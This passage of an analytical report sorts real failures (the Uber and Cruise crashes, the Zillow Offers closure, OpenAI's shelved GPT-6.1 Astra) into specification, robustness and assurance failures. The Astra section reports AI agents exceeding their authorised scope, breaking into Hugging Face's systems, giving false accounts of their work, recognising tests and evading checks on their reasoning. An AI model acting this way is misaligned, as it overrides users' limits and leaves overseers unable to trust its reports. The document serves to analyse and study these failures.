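The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Video showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. Records showed that a television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, although she told investigators that the phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. The investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have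 had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The investigators also found that Uber had made inattention more likely and harder to detect. In autumn 2017 the company cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely checked the recordings, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. The checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 identified 18 operators who broke the rule against using phones. The self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety.

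Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's commands if both sent them. After the crash, Uber's engineers and Volvo solved this integration problem.

#### What a single label would add

The findings cover specification, robustness and assurance, and several different changes might have saved the woman's life.

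| Change | Evidence that it would have helped | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Software that tracks people consistently and expects them to cross anywhere | Uber's simulation: no crash | Robustness |
| Immediate hard braking, even if a crash is unavoidable | The calculation above: a slower impact | Specification |
| An attentive operator | NTSB's finding: probably enough time to react | Assurance |
| Volvo's emergency braking left on | Volvo's simulation: no crash in 17 of 20 variations, and an impact below 10 mph in the other three | None |

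Both simulations came from companies with an interest in the result, and Volvo's assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Even so, the table shows that the question of which change would have saved the project has no single answer here. This report used that question earlier to sort practitioners' explanations.

The braking rule is the clearest specification failure. The software did what Uber had designed it to do, but the design gave no weight to making an unavoidable crash less severe. The misclassification is harder to call a robustness failure, because Arnold and Toner's definition requires abnormal or unexpected inputs. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and the company used motorised dummies to train operators for such encounters. Uber expected these pedestrians but relied on its operators to deal with them.

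An analyst who had to choose one label would probably choose assurance, because the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. That label would not cover the discarded positions or the braking rule, while "robustness" would draw attention to the software and away from the unwatched recordings. Once the chain of causes is known, a single label adds almost nothing, and it could lead a company to make one repair when it needs four. The NTSB's only recommendation to Uber was to finish setting up an organisation-wide system for managing safety.

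The investigation cannot show how often such failures happen. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. If fatal crashes happen at random, one fatal crash in 50,000 trips is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 2 million. Even that range is unreliable, because the NTSB investigated this route only after someone had died there. The crash also does not show how common the underlying faults are, since other companies may have used similar braking rules without a death that prompted an investigation.

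### Cruise and its regulators

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A car with a human driver hit her first and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the vehicle's data for an inquiry commissioned by Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to get out of traffic instead of staying where it was. One of the car's cameras captured the woman's feet and lower legs, but the software did not keep track of her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

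This was mainly a robustness failure, since pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions and the software misread an unusual one. It was also partly a specification failure if the designers should have required the car to confirm that nobody was underneath before moving. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change how they responded after a collision.

Cruise's dealings with regulators were a separate failure. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which led the commissioned inquiry and reported in January 2024, found that Cruise employees had played a video of the crash to officials without pointing out that the car had dragged the woman. The employees expected officials to notice the dragging in the video, but a poor internet connection may have kept some from seeing it clearly. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude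 towards regulators. It did not find that the evidence established an intention to mislead them.

Federal prosecutors later reached a harsher conclusion about one of the company's written reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The two conclusions do not directly contradict each other, because they rest on different evidence and legal questions, but the commissioned report alone gives a milder view of the company's conduct.

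California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing vehicle safety and misrepresentation by the company. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and said this was because of growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The vehicle's error contributed to these events, since Cruise would have had nothing to leave out of its account if the car had not dragged a pedestrian. But misleading a regulator is not a specification or robustness failure, and it could count as an assurance failure only if public officials, as well as operators, are among the people who must be able to monitor a system.

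These reports do not establish whether Cruise would have survived if it had described the whole accident on the first day. The department might have suspended the permits on safety grounds alone. But recording the cause of the withdrawal only as a misread collision would omit Cruise's incomplete account of the accident, which employees, lawyers and prosecutors spent the following year on.

### The closure of Zillow Offers

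Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. The business, Zillow Offers, needed to forecast each home's sale price several months ahead. If the forecast was too high, Zillow would pay too much, and if it was too low, the owner would sell to someone else.

On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". He added that expanding further would make the company's earnings and balance sheet too volatile. The business lost about $304 million in the third quarter, according to Michigan Public (2021), because Zillow had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. It bought 9,680 homes in those three months and sold only 3,032. The company planned to cut a quarter of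 its workforce.

The loss averages about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter. This figure is rough, since some of the loss may have come from homes Zillow bought earlier. The loss also depended partly on a new forecast, because most of the homes were still unsold.

#### Why errors in the same direction are so expensive

National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reported that Zillow had about 7,000 homes to sell for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each on average. Suppose that each forecast is typically wrong by 5%, and that the errors are unrelated. One home sells for $20,000 less than expected and another for $20,000 more, so most of the errors cancel out. The typical error on the whole stock is

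5% / √7,000 = 0.06%

or about $1.7 million. But if the whole market ends up 5% below the forecast, every error has the same sign and the company loses $140 million. Buying more homes protects a company against unrelated errors but increases what it can lose from a shared one. That would explain why Barton spoke of the risk of expanding.

Waiting makes the problem worse. If prices depart from the forecast by a random 1.5% each month, the typical error after *m* months is 1.5% × √*m*, or 2.6% after three months and 4.5% after nine. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reported that Zillow found prices too hard to forecast more than about six months ahead.

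Two weeks before the closure, Zillow had given a different reason for its troubles. It had stopped buying homes until the end of the year, and Newsday's *Zillow to close its home-flipping division, lay off 25% of staff* reported that it blamed a backlog of renovations and other work, caused by shortages of labour and supplies. Both explanations may be true. When a shortage of builders delays renovations by months, Zillow has to sell the home later than planned, and a forecast that was usable for the planned sale date can be poor for the later one.

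#### Whether the model failed

A forecasting model could also have performed well in testing and still lost money on the homes Zillow bought. In an invented example, 100 homes are each worth $400,000. The model values half of them at $420,000 and half at $380,000, so its average error is zero. If Zillow offers these amounts, owners who know what their homes are worth accept the high offers and reject the low ones, so the company buys 50 homes and overpays by $1 million. An evaluation on all 100 homes would not reveal this loss, because it depends on which offers the owners accept.

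Another explanation is that the model was about as good as it could be, and the business plan failed. A company that holds billions of dollars' worth of homes needs a lot of capital, and its profit on each home may be smaller than the unavoidable error in the forecast. Zillow's own account partly supports this. ZDNet reported that the need for capital was one of the company's reasons for closing Zillow Offers, and Barton's complaint about volatility would apply even to a forecast that was right on average. The Truth About Mortgage's *Zillow Offers Shuts Down Because It Can't Forecast Future Home Prices* adds that Zillow's letter to shareholders mentioned COVID-19 and an imbalance between supply and demand. The blog found the closure strange because the housing market had never been hotter.

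Records of each home's forecast, offer, renovation and sale could separate these explanations.

| Explanation | What the records would show | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicted the wrong thing | Forecasts right on average for all homes but too high for those Zillow bought | Specification |
| The market changed | Small errors at first, then large ones in the same direction | Robustness |
| Nobody acted on early signs | Homes selling below forecast while purchases continued at the same pace | Assurance |
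| Renovations took too long | Losses concentrated among homes that waited longest | None |
| The business plan was unsound | Errors no larger than any good forecaster would make, but too large for the business to bear | None |

To buy homes faster, managers may also have offered more than the model recommended. In that case, the records would show a gap between forecasts and offers, and the fault would not be in the model.

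The company's explanation is close to the business-plan explanation, because Zillow said that prices were less predictable than it had assumed, and that assumption was part of its plan. If no available model could have predicted prices well enough, the case resembles the tasks that RAND's interviewees described as too hard for AI, and it is not a specification, robustness or assurance failure. The pandemic had plainly changed the market, but the announcement does not establish that a better model was possible, so it is weak evidence that Zillow Offers was a robustness failure.

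Zillow had legal reasons to report its losses accurately to investors but no obligation to publish an analysis of the model. Its managers also had an interest in blaming an unpredictable market rather than saying they had bought too many homes too quickly.

### OpenAI's shelved model

GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare public example of a system that its developer stopped before release because of its behaviour. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, as a successor to GPT-6 Astra that needed less human help with long tasks, but decided against it in late September. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done.

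In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, or used external tools when that was unsafe. It also sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. At the same time, it had become less likely to give up on a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles.

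A simple calculation shows how an objective can get this balance wrong. Suppose an agent often meets obstacles during its work. Nine in ten are ordinary problems that the user wants it to solve, such as a missing file, and one in ten is a limit that it should respect, such as a locked account. The agent cannot tell them apart. If each finished task earns one point and each breach of a limit costs *c* points, pushing on earns more than stopping to ask whenever

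0.9 × 1 > 0.1 × *c*

or when *c* is less than 9. An objective that penalises a breach by only five points would teach the agent to push on every time. Users could lose far more than five tasks' worth of value from one serious breach.

If something like this happened during training, GPT-6.1 Astra had a specification failure. But the objective may have been sound and the model may have failed to recognise unusual limits, which would be closer to a robustness failure. OpenAI seems not to have known the cause when it made its decision, because Digital Trends reported that it planned to investigate why the model had got worse. The false accounts matter for assurance because a user who relies on the agent's own report cannot monitor its work properly. But the tests caught the problem before release, so OpenAI's checks worked in this respect.

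#### What the tests could establish

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the new model exceeded its scope in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol running without its usual safeguards.

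A result of 0% says little without the number of attempts. If a model breaks its limits in 3% of cases, the chance that it will break none in 100 attempts is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

so even 100 clean attempts could not rule out a rate of nearly 3%. The test may also miss kinds of behaviour that another test would find. Mint reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. The two tests therefore ranked the same two models in opposite orders. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published account of the model's safety tests: the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

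OpenAI published no comparable percentage when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* noted that the original report did not name the evaluations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model exceeded its scope in 1% of tests or 30%. They also cannot check whether cost, weak results elsewhere or pressure on the company influenced the decision. OpenAI was already under scrutiny over its agents' conduct, and its chief executive had just backed calls for slower AI development, so announcing that it had held back an unsafe model also helped its reputation.

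Reporters could easily confuse the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, with an internal OpenAI model that reached the internet during training on 20 September, although it was supposed to be offline. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. According to Mint, OpenAI said this model was not Astra. Recording the two events as one would wrongly attribute an actual breach to a model that OpenAI rejected because of its test results.

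#### The model that replaced it

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported on 17 November that OpenAI was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after it had held back the earlier version. OpenAI had also paused training for its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting off the models' internet access. A survey would record one failure and one success if it counted each version as a project, but a short delay if it counted the whole Astra line as one project.

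The new version did not fully solve the reporting problem. According to OpenAI's safety summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they act as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading checks on its written reasoning.

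OpenAI chose to release this model and disclose these weaknesses. The summary compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, not with the version OpenAI shelved, so it does not show how much the company improved the model in those seven weeks or how bad the reporting has to be before OpenAI stops a release.
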